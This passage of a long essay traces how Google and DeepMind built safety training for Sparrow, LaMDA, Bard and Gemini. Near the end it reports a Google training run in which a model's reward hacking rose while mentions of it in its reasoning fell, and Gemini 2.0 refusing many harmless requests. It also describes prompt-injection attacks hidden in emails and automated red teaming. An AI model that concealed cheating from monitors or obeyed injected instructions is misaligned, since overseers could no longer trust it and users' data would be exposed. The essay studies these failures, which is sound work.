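DeepMind also gave up the chance to learn from users. A few thousand ordinary people would have tried things that none of the raters' tasks included. They would probably have found failures like the racist poetry within hours.

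Hassabis has conceded part of this argument. According to TBPN Digest, he told Mallaby that the public turned out to be much more tolerant of invented answers than Google had assumed. If fear of a backlash was the main reason for waiting, Google misjudged the risk.

But public tolerance of invented answers doesn't necessarily make people safe, because they may not notice those answers, and DeepMind's trust ratings couldn't rule that out for Sparrow. Companies that moved faster also had trouble. By March 2023, Axios noted, developers had withdrawn or restricted several systems, including Meta's Galactica and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, after the systems produced false information or, in some cases, threats.

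DeepMind's caution was also fairly normal at the time. *Book review*, an assessment of Mallaby's biography on the forum LessWrong, says that AI companies generally seemed careful about releasing new models until OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar. On this account, DeepMind was following a custom that worked only while every competitor followed it. Releasing Sparrow in September 2022 might have started the same race two months earlier.

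A small private trial that autumn could have avoided much of this dilemma. Invited users would have exposed some of the failures that raters missed, and DeepMind could have ended the trial if those failures were serious. DeepMind is not known to have considered one until after ChatGPT's release, which made a slow, private trial look like falling behind.

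## Why Bard launched on LaMDA

Bard, Google's first public chatbot, launched on LaMDA, a family of conversational models from Google's own research division. Google had kept LaMDA from the public for much the same reasons that DeepMind gave for holding back Sparrow. LaMDA had its own safety training, which its developers described eight months before the Sparrow paper.

### A model that grades its own answers

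*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas et al., 2022) describes three versions of the model, with 2 billion, 8 billion and 137 billion parameters. Half of the pre-training data was dialogue from public forums, so the model could hold a conversation before fine-tuning, but its replies could be as offensive as forum posts. For example, it suggested sending homeless people off to war when a tester asked how to get rid of them.

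The LaMDA team wrote a list of safety objectives based on Google's AI Principles, which the company published in 2018. The objectives covered content that could cause harm, including medical and financial advice, as well as unfair treatment of social groups, misinformation, and taking sides on political candidates.

Google employees and paid crowdworkers, all in the United States, held about 8,000 conversations with LaMDA, totaling 48,000 turns. Some chatted naturally, some raised sensitive subjects, and some tried to provoke an unsafe answer. Three raters checked each response against the safety objectives. A response counted as safe only if, for every objective, at least two raters saw no violation. About 86% of responses passed.

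LaMDA then learned to predict these ratings during fine-tuning. It received a conversation, a response and the name of a quality such as "unsafe", and learned to produce the raters' rating as the next token. The same model could therefore write a response and rate it, and the rating took little extra computation because the model had already processed the text.

In use, LaMDA writes several candidate responses and discards any whose predicted safety falls below a threshold. It ranks the rest on predicted quality:

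score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Take again the user who asks whether to move all their savings into gold. The numbers here are invented, with a safety threshold of 0.8:

| Candidate | Predicted safety | Quality score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, buy now", with reasons | 0.30 | 4.4 | Discarded |
| Explains gold prices, suggests an adviser | 0.95 | 3.9 | Shown to the user |
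| "That's a big decision" | 0.98 | 3.0 | Ranked second |

Sparrow's reinforcement learning changed the model's weights, but because it summed its rewards, an answer people liked could score highest despite breaking a rule. LaMDA's threshold prevents this, but it only removes bad answers after the model has written them.

The team also tried to make LaMDA write fewer bad answers in the first place. They had the model grade 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pre-training data, kept the 800,000 that scored well, and fine-tuned LaMDA on those. Thoppilan and colleagues did not separate the effect of this step from that of the filter.

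Together, the two steps worked well on the team's own test of 1,458 turns from provocative conversations kept out of training. The table also gives results for groundedness, the share of responses making factual claims that raters could trace to a known source. The team improved groundedness separately by training LaMDA to check its drafts with a search tool, a calculator and a translator.

| Size | Safe responses, pre-trained only | Safe responses, full LaMDA | Grounded responses, pre-trained only | Grounded responses, full LaMDA |
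|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 84.8% | 93.8% | 45.0% | 53.0% |
| 8 billion | 87.5% | 93.5% | 47.1% | 64.6% |
| 137 billion | 88.0% | 95.2% | 57.9% | 73.2% |

Fine-tuning cut unsafe responses from the largest model from 12% to about 5%. Model size made much less difference, and the smallest model with fine-tuning was safer than the largest without it, though raters could trace slightly fewer of the smaller model's factual responses to a source. These percentages aren't comparable with Sparrow's 8%, which counted whole conversations in which a person could adapt the attack.

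Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged that merging every safety objective into one score made it hard to tell one kind of failure from another or to treat some as more serious. They also acknowledged that their testers were good at finding common problems but not rare ones. Even the examples they chose to publish included some poor answers. When a user said they felt depressed, the fine-tuned model recommended a stand-up show, saying they would "forget about it" afterwards.

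In another example, a tester asked LaMDA whether it had ever bullied anyone. It answered that it had insulted a girl's hair in first grade, and it apologised to her by name. Sparrow's rules would have prohibited that answer because they banned claims to a human life or human feelings. LaMDA's objectives had no such rule, although the team warned that people might mistake systems like it for humans or attribute a personality to them.

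### The chatbot Google kept to itself

LaMDA's predecessor was Meena, a chatbot from Google Brain. When Adiwardana and Luong (2020) announced it in January 2020, in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, they wrote that Google would not release a demonstration for the time being because of the challenges of safety and bias. Nobody had published evidence that Meena was safe. The accompanying paper, *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020), measured only whether Meena's replies made sense and were specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 79% on those two measures, and people averaged 86%. The researchers noted that they gave no one an incentive to chat with it adversarially.

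Daniel De Freitas, who had started Meena as a side project, and Noam Shazeer, who joined him later, wanted people outside Google to use it. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* reports that they asked Google to let outside researchers try the chatbot, to build it into the Google Assistant and to demonstrate it publicly. Executives turned them down several times. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until 2020, said the company's leaders thought Meena fell short of the AI Principles on safety and fairness. A Google spokesman said only that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that Google had barred wider releases for various reasons.

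The two men left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, which had its own chatbots on the market by the following year. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had become convinced that LaMDA was sentient, told the same reporters that Google had considered releasing a version at its annual conference in May 2022, but decided against it once his conclusions began to cause controversy inside the company. The link between his claims and that decision is based on his account. Google fired him that year after he published his conversations with the model, and has said that his concerns lacked merit.

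Employees also described a fear of harming Google's reputation and its search advertising. At a staff meeting in December 2022, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, given how long it had had LaMDA. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, replied that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", according to a CNBC report relayed by Entrepreneur.

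The following autumn, Google was on trial for illegally monopolising search. Alba and Nylen (2023), in *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*, reported that the Justice Department accused Google of holding back generative AI to protect its monopoly. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google Search, testified that the company had thought it "not quite yet responsible" to release the technology because of concerns about factuality and toxicity.

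Both sides had a stake in the explanation for the delay. The government had to prove harm to consumers, and delayed technology would have counted as harm, while Google needed an innocent explanation. Adiwardana and Luong had cited safety months before the government sued, which supports Google's explanation. But safety worries in a research team don't rule out commercial worries among the executives who made the decision.

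The Justice Department's best evidence was how quickly Google launched its own tools after Microsoft entered the market. The department took this as proof that Google had been ready all along, but Google may instead have become willing to release something it still considered unready.

### A lower bar

The most detailed evidence comes from Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. The workers said senior leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT came out, and became more willing to take risks. The leaders believed the public would forgive a product's faults if Google called it an experiment.

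According to The Decoder's *Google Bard gets logic update and more capable language models*, Sundar Pichai denied declaring a code red himself, but said others might have used the phrase in emails. He agreed that he had told teams to move with urgency.

The Bloomberg report contains firmer evidence than the disputed phrase. Google scored products on their readiness for release in several categories. In December Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group responsible for upholding the AI Principles that it might have to compromise to speed up launches. Products would still need to score 100% on child safety, but she suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. Google had cited bias as a reason for withholding Meena, as DeepMind had for Sparrow. After ChatGPT's release, Google had more to lose by waiting, and it opened Bard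 to the public less than four months later.

### Why a small LaMDA

In *An important next step on our AI journey* (2023), Pichai announced on 6 February that Bard would start with a "lightweight" version of LaMDA. He wrote that this much smaller model needed significantly less computing power, so Google could offer it to more people and collect more feedback.

The computing needed to produce each word rises roughly in line with a model's size. Pichai didn't give the size of Bard's model, but the 8-billion-parameter version in the 2022 LaMDA paper would have needed about a seventeenth as much computing per word as the largest one. The Decoder pointed out that small models also save money, which matters to a company that might answer hundreds of millions of questions a day.

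After users compared Bard unfavourably with ChatGPT, Pichai put more emphasis on caution. AI Business' *Google to Boost Capabilities of its Bard Chatbot* quoted him as saying "we put one of our smaller models out there" and "we were careful". He said Google wanted to see what people would ask and to build what he called a trust and safety layer.

In the 2022 tests, the small versions of LaMDA were slightly less safe than the largest and much less likely to give answers that raters could trace to a source, so a smaller model wasn't necessarily a more careful choice. If the same was true of Bard's version, Google gave up some accuracy to reach more users. A small model could still have been the cautious choice in another sense, because it has fewer abilities for people to misuse, but Pichai didn't make that argument.

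Pichai explained why Google used a small version of LaMDA, but not why it chose LaMDA. The reasons for that choice have to be inferred, but several are easy to see. Google owned the model and already had teams working with it. Fox Business reported that the Assistant team had experimented with using LaMDA to answer questions, and that the search division had been running internal demonstrations with similar tools since early 2022. Sparrow belonged to DeepMind, which was still separate.

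LaMDA was also ready for conversation. Google had more capable language models, as Pichai later acknowledged, including PaLM, a large general-purpose model. But LaMDA had been built for dialogue from the start, and its developers had years of ratings from people who had chatted with it. Some members of the public had also tried it in limited demonstrations, which Google opened in August 2022 through an app called AI Test Kitchen. Bard's early move to PaLM suggests that Google chose LaMDA for its readiness and replaced it when a stronger model was available.

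None of this shows that Google compared LaMDA with Sparrow and rejected Sparrow. With a launch only weeks away, it may never have made the comparison.

### The launch

Google announced Bard the day before Microsoft showed a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. At first only selected testers could use Bard. Pichai promised to combine their feedback with internal testing so that Bard's answers would meet a "high bar for quality, safety and groundedness".

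One of Google's own demonstrations failed to meet that standard almost immediately. In it, Bard listed discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope that a parent could share with a nine-year-old, and wrongly claimed that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers had done that in 2004 with a telescope in Chile. The mistake made the news on 8 February, and Alphabet's market value fell by about $100 billion that day. Microsoft's demonstration of Bing also contained factual errors, as Fox Business noted, but they attracted less attention.

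That same month, a Google employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people saw the note, and many agreed, according to Insurance Journal. Shortly before opening Bard to the public, Google asked its employees to try it. One called it "a pathological liar". Another found that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third said that its scuba diving advice "would likely result in serious injury or death".

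These answers are worrying for LaMDA's safety method as well as its accuracy. The 2022 objectives covered health and safety claims, including claims about how dangerous an activity is, so the filter should have caught advice like this. Perhaps the smaller model judged its own answers badly, or Google had changed the objectives or the threshold for Bard. The employees' messages show only Bard's answers, and Google may have corrected some problems before Bard's public release.

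In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation concluding that Bard could cause harm and wasn't ready. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled the reviewers. She replied that the decision hadn't been hers alone. By her account, she added to their list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders from product, research and business. They approved a limited experimental launch with "continuing pre-training, enhanced guardrails, and appropriate disclaimers".

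Gennai disputed who made the decision, but not that her reviewers had advised against the launch. Her statement also means that the people who went ahead had seen the objections. Google spokesperson Brian Gabriel told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in the teams that apply its principles. Some employees defended the launch, saying that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. The report includes no test results that would settle the disagreement.

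On 21 March Google began opening Bard to people in the United States and the United Kingdom who had signed up. *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023) lists the protections. Google was using human feedback and evaluation to improve the system, and it capped the number of exchanges in a conversation to keep Bard helpful and on topic. It displayed a notice that Bard was an experiment and wouldn't always get things right. Users could often choose from several drafts, and they could click a "Google it" button to open a search and check an answer.

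Some of these measures, such as the "Google it" button, relied on users to doubt an answer and check it themselves, whereas Sparrow put a quoted passage beside its factual claims without being asked. Hsiao and Collins acknowledged the problem with an example in which Bard listed easy houseplants and got the scientific name of one wrong.

Google replaced Bard's lightweight LaMDA model within weeks. Pichai told a New York Times podcast that comparing Bard with ChatGPT was like racing a "souped-up Civic" against sports cars, and that Google clearly had more capable models. The Decoder reported that an update released alongside the interview moved Bard to some of the PaLM models, which were better at logic and mathematics. PaLM 2 followed in May.

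When Google switched Bard from LaMDA to PaLM, it could reuse the rules and raters' judgements from LaMDA's safety training, but not the adjustments to LaMDA's weights. It would have had to repeat the fine-tuning on PaLM, and the reports of the switch don't describe how it did so.

### What Bard owed to DeepMind

The LaMDA paper documents little influence from DeepMind. Thoppilan and colleagues all listed Google, not DeepMind, as their affiliation. They did cite a 2021 survey of the risks of language models by Laura Weidinger and others at DeepMind, including Geoffrey Irving and Amelia Glaese from the Sparrow project, and wrote that LaMDA's safety objectives were "consistent with" it. This sounds more as if they checked a finished list against the survey than drew the list from it, and they traced the objectives to Google's AI Principles. They also thanked Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder,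 who had moved to Google by then, without specifying his contribution.

Sparrow came too late to have influenced the method in the LaMDA paper, but it could have influenced Google's work in the 14 months between that paper and Bard's public opening. Thoppilan and colleagues called their work a recipe rather than a final version, and Google later said it had continued to improve LaMDA's safety and accuracy. The "human feedback and evaluation" in the launch announcement might mean LaMDA's safety ratings, reinforcement learning of the kind used for Sparrow, or both. Pichai's announcement said Bard was based on LaMDA and mentioned DeepMind once, for advancing AI research alongside Google's own teams.

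Similarities between Bard and Sparrow are weak evidence of a connection, because LaMDA had most of the shared features before Sparrow did. LaMDA's developers had already written rules, paid people to provoke the model, given it a search tool and had it choose among several candidate answers. If there was any borrowing, DeepMind more likely borrowed from Google. Sparrow's rule-by-rule training went further than LaMDA's, but there is no documented link between that training and Bard's first model.

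## What the Gemini reports say about safety fine-tuning

Google has published much more about how it trained Gemini to be safe than about how it moved Bard's safety training from LaMDA to PaLM. The first account of Gemini's safety training is in *Gemini*, the technical report on version 1.0. Google revised the report after renaming Bard in February 2024, and the revised version describes the process step by step.

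### From a policy to training examples

The Gemini Team first drew up a list of about 20 types of harm, based on Google's safety policy for the models, and looked for prompts of each type across many uses. The three it named were hate speech, medical advice without a sound basis, and suggestions of dangerous behaviour. The policy covered child sexual abuse, hate speech, harassment, malicious content, and dangerous content such as guidance on making weapons. Under separate guidelines, the models were meant to give neutral answers based on consensus facts, or several perspectives where no consensus exists.

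The team chose the flat-Earth request to show what its training had achieved. The request fits none of the named policy areas, though the guideline on consensus facts comes closest. The team described it as a real prompt that it had tested, but didn't give its harm type or say whether the model had also trained on it, so its path through the steps below is an illustration.

The team collected harm-inducing prompts in three ways. Policy experts and engineers wrote some after seeing a model fail. For example, an engineer who saw Bard design a flat-Earth website might add a request for a museum label denying the Moon landings. The team also had a capable language model generate prompts from policy instructions and seed keywords. For hate speech, the keywords were words describing a demographic group. Other prompts came from automated red teaming, in which software attacks the model and keeps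 the prompts that produce violations.

These methods miss different failures. People tend to write variations on failures they already know about. Automated red teaming can find unexpected failures, but only if the automatic judge classifies them as violations.

Each prompt then needed an example of a good response. People supplied some of these, and the rest came from the procedure "loosely inspired" by Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in December 2022.

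In Anthropic's method, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer according to a principle from a written list called the "constitution", and rewrites the answer. The developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. They then have a model choose between pairs of answers according to the principles, and train the reward model on these choices instead of human ratings of harmlessness.

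The Gemini Team used variants of Google's content policy as constitutions, worded differently for different types of harm. For elections and similar controversies, for instance, the team instructed the model not to take sides. A language model revised draft responses to follow these constitutions and chose among several candidates.

The flat-Earth request might have been handled as follows. A model drafts the requested web page. It then receives the draft with a policy passage about not presenting falsehoods as fact, and writes several revisions. One only refuses, one adds a small disclaimer to the same page, and one explains the problem and offers to help with a satirical version. The model picks the last, a person may check it, and the prompt and chosen response become one SFT example.

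The main advantage of this procedure is that Google can apply a policy to the training data without anyone writing thousands of answers by hand. If Google changes the policy's wording on elections, it can run the prompts again. But the revising model can misapply the policy, and its mistakes go into the training data unless a person catches them.

Google adopted only part of Anthropic's method, though it used the same name. The Gemini Team described a model choosing between candidate responses to make supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples, whereas Anthropic's model chose between responses to train a reward model. The team described using human feedback for reinforcement learning, but a caption elsewhere in the report refers to "human-AI feedback", so models may have supplied some of the ratings too.

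### Teaching the policy instead of the example

The team reported two difficulties with this work. The first was the conflict between harmlessness and helpfulness, which Sparrow's developers had also faced. The second was that new kinds of harmful prompt appear all the time, and Google wanted to address each one quickly with a fix that also worked on prompts nobody had tried yet.

Those two aims conflict. The quickest fix for the flat-Earth website is to add that prompt and a good response to the training data. The model might then learn to respond cautiously to the words "flat Earth". It would still write the museum label about the Moon landings, and it might refuse to help a teacher explain how the ancient Greeks knew the Earth was round.

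To address this, the team generated training data with chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it responds. They based the reasoning on the safety policies so that the models would work with policy concepts rather than individual harmful examples. Given the website request, a model might first note that the user wants a false claim to look credible, then decide what it can offer. The same reasoning would apply to the Moon landings request but not to the teacher's.

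The team said it had "found it worthwhile" to do this. Having run the training, it was well placed to judge, but it published no comparison with the simpler approach.

### Preferences, pictures and languages

The team next collected safety preference data, which consisted of comparisons between responses. It selected the prompts and responses based on the failures it had observed and its list of policy categories. It then added the comparisons to the training data for the general reward model, whereas DeepMind had used a separate model to detect broken rules in Sparrow's responses.

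One reward model therefore learned what people prefer in poems, computer code and answers to conspiracy theorists. This helps because a single score can reflect both the harm in the flat-Earth page and the unhelpfulness of refusing outright. But the model's accuracy on safety depends on what share of the comparisons concerned safety. If only one in a hundred did, the model could predict raters' choices very well on average and still get many of the safety comparisons wrong. The team didn't report the actual share.

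The team found that text-only SFT data was "ineffective" for harmful prompts that combined text with an image, so it built separate safety datasets that included images. This suggests that a model that had learned to decline the request for the flat-Earth website might still have written a persuasive caption for a drawing of a flat Earth.

The most useful finding in the team's account of the method, though given without figures, is that what the model learned about harm in one kind of input did not reliably carry over to others. This was true even though Gemini 1.0 was trained on text, images, audio and video together from the start of pre-training. A team that reused a method from research on text-only chatbots would therefore have had to collect new data before it worked on images in Gemini.

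Google had experts in each region choose the topics for its multilingual safety data, because hate speech in Japan and the United States differs in its targets as well as its words. Translating American examples into Japanese would have taught the model about the wrong groups.

### The chatbot version and the developer version

Google called the chatbot variants of Gemini 1.0 the Apps models, and the variants for outside developers the API models. The ordinary chatbot used the mid-sized Pro, and Gemini Advanced used the larger Ultra. Developers might use the API models to build another chatbot or a non-conversational product, such as a tool for editing text.

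The variants shared the same pre-trained models, post-training stages and model safety policy. The Gemini Team wrote that it used its safety measures "across Gemini Advanced and Gemini API Ultra models". That phrase leaves out Pro, but the improved flat-Earth answer came from a chatbot running on Pro, so Pro evidently received some safety training too.

It is less clear whether Google trained the variants on the same safety examples in the same proportions. It would have had reasons to vary them, since a company that moderates online comments needs a model that will read and classify hateful messages, while a member of the public chatting with Gemini seldom does.

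Google checked the API models against its content policy without the filters users would normally have, to see how the models themselves behaved. It tested Gemini Advanced as a product, with the filters on, and ran extra checks on the chatbot's tone. A good result for Gemini Advanced could therefore be partly due to its filters. A safety technique that worked in one variant also may not have been used in the other.

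Google later stopped describing its models as a pair of variants. In 2025 it said that Gemini "or a custom version of Gemini" ran in Search, the NotebookLM research tool, the coding agent Jules and other products. "Custom" could mean anything from different system instructions to further training.

### More data and fewer refusals

Google's later remarks on Gemini 1.5, the next generation, mostly compare it with newer models. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a Google technical report that also covers Gemini 2.0, reports that 1.5 and 2.5 used the same general kind of post-training data: instructions paired with responses, human preferences, and examples of tool use.

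Google also trained the smaller models in both generations by distillation, in which a small model learns to match the probabilities a larger one assigns to each next token. A small model might pick up some of the larger model's caution or faults this way before its own safety training begins, but Google didn't measure how much.

Google says Gemini 2.0 was substantially safer than 1.5 but refused a wide range of harmless requests. The company made reducing these refusals a priority for 2.5. It put more computing power into reinforcement learning and used Gemini to help check the quality of training data.

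It also covered both what the model should do and what it shouldn't. The prohibited content now fell under six headings: child sexual abuse, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit material, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific or medical consensus. Google also set two aims, which it called "desiderata". Gemini should refuse only when no response could meet the user's goals without breaking the policy. If it had to refuse, it should do so respectfully and without guessing at the user's motives.

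Google's idea of a safe response changed between Gemini 1.0 and 2.5, along with its methods. In the flat-Earth answer that Google praised in the 1.0 report, the chatbot called the project "ethically questionable" and urged the user to think critically. A flat-Earth web page falls under none of the six headings, although Google didn't claim that they covered everything. For 2.5, Google wanted safe responses that avoided "lecturing end users", so a rater applying the new aims could reasonably have marked the old answer down.

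### Safety before post-training

For Gemini 2.5, Google listed three measures it took during pre-training. It filtered the data for material covered by its strictest policies, as it had filtered data for harmful content in Gemini 1.0. It also used conditional pre-training, which it did not explain, and tested the model's flexibility before post-training began.

In other published research, conditional pre-training means labelling the text that a model learns from, though Google's version may differ. A classifier might mark one forum post as toxic and another as harmless, with the label placed in front of each. The model learns what kind of text follows each label, and developers can later ask for the harmless kind. Compared with filtering, this lets the model learn what abuse looks like, so that it can recognise abuse, while making it easier to steer the model away from producing any.

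Google introduced the test of flexibility with Gemini 2.0. It measures whether developers can steer a model towards different viewpoints and values, and Google said this flexibility helps to align the model later. The reasoning is presumably that post-training mostly draws out what a model can already do. If a pre-trained model can argue only one side of a political question, a few thousand examples of balanced answers may not make it balanced. Google published neither the questions nor the scores.

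### Critics and continuous tests

SFT for Gemini 2.5 kept the main features of the earlier method. Google gathered hostile prompts from other models, automated tools and conversations with people. It corrected bad responses using human editors and data recipes that it again described as "loosely inspired" by Constitutional AI. It now corrected unnecessary refusals as well as policy violations. After each round, automatic tests checked whether a safety change had made something else worse.

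Automated red teaming had become a large part of this work. Some copies of Gemini acted as attackers, writing prompts in ordinary language to draw a bad response from the model under test. Other Gemini models scored the responses, and the attackers used those scores to improve their next attempts. The scoring followed guidelines supplied by policy experts, along with some that Gemini wrote and people reviewed. Google said this method could generate thousands of informative examples an hour, covering unhelpful, biased or badly phrased responses as well as dangerous ones. Google used them to build both tests and training sets.

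Gemini models wrote the attacks, responded to them and judged the responses. This let Google find problems much faster than with human testers alone, but the process could miss a kind of harm that Gemini models generally fail to recognise. Google continued to use human red teams and outside testers, who are more likely to notice such harm.

The biggest change was in reinforcement learning. Google called the new version RL\*F, for reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback, and its reward combined scores from a Data Reward Model and a critic. The Data Reward Model was trained on people's comparisons between responses, much like the reward model for 1.0. The critic was a language model that received written instructions and graded each response against a rubric.

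For the flat-Earth request, a rubric might contain three questions: does the response present a false claim as fact, does it offer the user something useful, and does it lecture? If Google decided that Gemini was lecturing too much, it could rewrite the last question and test the new rubric on old responses without collecting more data for the critic. To change the Data Reward Model's judgement, it would have to ask people for more comparisons.

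The weight given to each score could determine what the model learns. As an invented example, suppose the Data Reward Model gives the full flat-Earth page 2.0 and an offer of satire 1.2, because people like getting what they asked for, while the critic gives them −1.0 and 0.9. A simple sum favours the satire, 2.1 to 1.0. If the human-preference score counted three times as much, the full page would score higher, 5.0 to 4.5. Google has not published the formula it used.

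Google also ran safety tests continuously during RL\*F. Reinforcement learning can go wrong gradually, as a model learns to give odd responses that score well. A test at the end would show the damage but not when it began. With continuous tests, developers can stop a run or go back to an earlier version.

Google also trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore hidden instructions in the material it reads, a threat that the 1.0 recipe had hardly addressed. An email, for example, might contain an order to send the user's private details to a stranger. A policy on harmful requests doesn't help, because the user has asked for nothing harmful. Google generated attacks of this kind and used them in training. It credited this training with making 2.5 more resistant than earlier models, though 2.5 differed from them in many other ways, and it referred readers to a separate paper for the details.

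### Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives a much shorter account of safety training than earlier reports. It lists six measures without explaining how Google carried out any of them. The four training measures are data filtering, conditional pre-training, SFT and RL\*F. The other two are the safety policies with their desiderata, and protections built into the products, such as filters.

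The four training methods in that list all appear in the account of Gemini 2.5, and the safety policy has the same six headings. Google probably kept the general approach, but it must have applied it afresh, because Gemini 3 Pro was "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". The methods could also have changed greatly without changing the list, for example if the critic was given a completely new rubric.

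Google DeepMind said in the card's introduction that it was giving more essential information than before, which seems fair for data sources. It listed public datasets, crawled web pages, licensed material, synthetic data and information from users of Google's products, but the detail was limited. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that scores AI companies on openness, gave Google a score of zero in its *Google Transparency Report* on disclosing which of its services supply the most user data for training.

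Later documents are often shorter still because they refer back to earlier ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for its evaluation approach and safety policies. The company's index, *Model cards*, lists later cards for Flash models numbered 3.5 to 3.8, issued between May and September 2026.

Google's general description of its approach changed little that year. Google said in its *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) that it used SFT and reinforcement learning to align its models with its content policies. It also added filters and "conditional system instructions" outside the model. A model presumably receives these instructions only in certain situations, such as when a conversation turns to self-harm.

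Google returned to a long report for its newest generation of models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has more than 90 pages, but the section on model training takes up at most two. Most of the rest covers dangerous abilities, safeguards against misuse and the risk of losing control of AI systems.

The Argon report includes a measurement of how a training choice affected a model, which is rare in Google's documents. Cheng (2026) quoted the result in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong. Google examined what happens when training puts pressure on the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The behaviour in question was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task, for instance by rigging the tests that its code is supposed to pass.

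Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while words related to hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google removed "thought visibility", presumably by hiding the reasoning from whatever scored the model, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

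The comparison supports Google's conclusion that direct pressure on the reasoning made the model mention cheating less. It is only one small run, and Cheng quoted it in a discussion of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning, not of safety fine-tuning. But it is relevant to RL\*F because a critic that could read a model's reasoning and penalized suspicious plans might teach the model to stop writing them down, which would leave people who monitor that reasoning with less evidence.

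### What Google has left out

The amount Google published about its method varied a great deal between Gemini 1.0, 2.5 and 3 Pro:

| | Gemini 1.0 | Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt sources | Staff, a language model and automated red teaming | Conversations with people, other models and automated red teaming | Not described |
| SFT method | Human responses, plus revision guided by policy text | Similar, with corrections for over-refusal | Named only |
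| Reward design | Safety comparisons added to a general reward model | Human-preference model combined with a critic | Named only |
| Data sizes | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Mixture shares | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Ablations | Text-only safety data failed on image prompts, no figures | None for content safety | None |

Mixture shares are the proportions of different kinds of data, and an ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one part of the training to see what it contributed. Without mixture shares or ablations, an outsider can list the parts of Gemini's safety training but can't tell which of them mattered. For all three generations, Google also withheld the full list of harm types, the policy text that served as a constitution and, once training used critics, the critics' rubrics, so nobody outside the company could repeat the training, even with a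 comparable model.

Google isn't known to have explained these omissions. When critics complained about the thin model card for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a spokesperson told Fortune that the company would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". That would explain a short card for 3.1 Pro, but the full reports on 1.0 and 2.5 leave out the same numbers.

Competition is a likely reason Google doesn't disclose how much safety data it uses or how it weights a critic against human preferences. Those details could save a rival months of experiments. Naming Constitutional AI revealed little, since Anthropic had already published the method.

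Security could explain some of the reports' omissions. An attacker who had the critics' rubrics and the training prompts could look for whatever they failed to cover. This is a good reason to keep the prompts private, but a much weaker reason to withhold their number, which reveals almost nothing about what they missed.

Google may also have less to disclose than the table suggests. It refined its recipe over many versions of each model, so a single figure for the size of the safety data might not exist. It may never have run some of the missing ablations, since training a large model several times to compare methods is expensive. It could have used smaller models, as it did to choose the pre-training data mixture for Gemini 1.0. At least one comparison of Gemini's training stages appeared outside the model reports, in *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*.

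## Which parts of Sparrow reappear in Gemini

The clearest thing Google took from Sparrow is a way of testing for bias. *Gemini*, the report on version 1.0, cites the Sparrow paper only once, for the set-up of three bias tests, and never in its account of safety training. Google's reference list for Gemini 2.5 leaves the paper out. Even so, most parts of Sparrow have a counterpart in Gemini:

| Part | Sparrow | Gemini | Documented link |
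|---|---|---|---|
| Written standards | 23 short rules | A safety policy, divided into about 20 types of harm for version 1.0 | None, but both projects used the same DeepMind survey of risks |
| Human ratings | One rule at a time | Comparisons between responses | None |
| Reward | Separate rule and preference models | Safety comparisons in a general reward model (1.0), human preferences plus a critic (2.5) | None |
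| Attacks | Paid raters and a language model | Staff, outside testers and automated red teaming | Google cited a DeepMind method that Sparrow also used |
| Sources | A web passage beside factual claims | Search as one of several tools | Google cited GopherCite, Sparrow's predecessor |
| Bias tests | Winogender, Winobias and BBQ | The same three | Google cited Sparrow |

No component of Sparrow is known to run in a Gemini product. The bias tests gave Gemini's developers information, and Google has acknowledged DeepMind's research on one method of attack. Gemini's rules, ratings and rewards resemble Sparrow's, but no direct link is known.

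Where Gemini resembles Sparrow, both may have borrowed from the same earlier work. Glaese and colleagues pointed out that several companies were building chatbots in similar ways by 2022. OpenAI's WebGPT had shown raters excerpts from web pages, and Anthropic had used reinforcement learning to make an assistant helpful and harmless. DeepMind took Sparrow's three goals from Anthropic's "helpful, honest, and harmless", changing "honest" to "correct" because its methods didn't address honesty directly.

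### What Google credited

The Gemini Team tested for bias using DeepMind's set-up and bias score. Sparrow's bias on BBQ had risen after reinforcement learning, but Gemini's average score stayed close to zero on a scale from −1 to 1. The team reported that accuracy on most of these datasets was approaching 99%, which left little to measure, and said it was working on new tests. These results gave the developers little reason to change the model.

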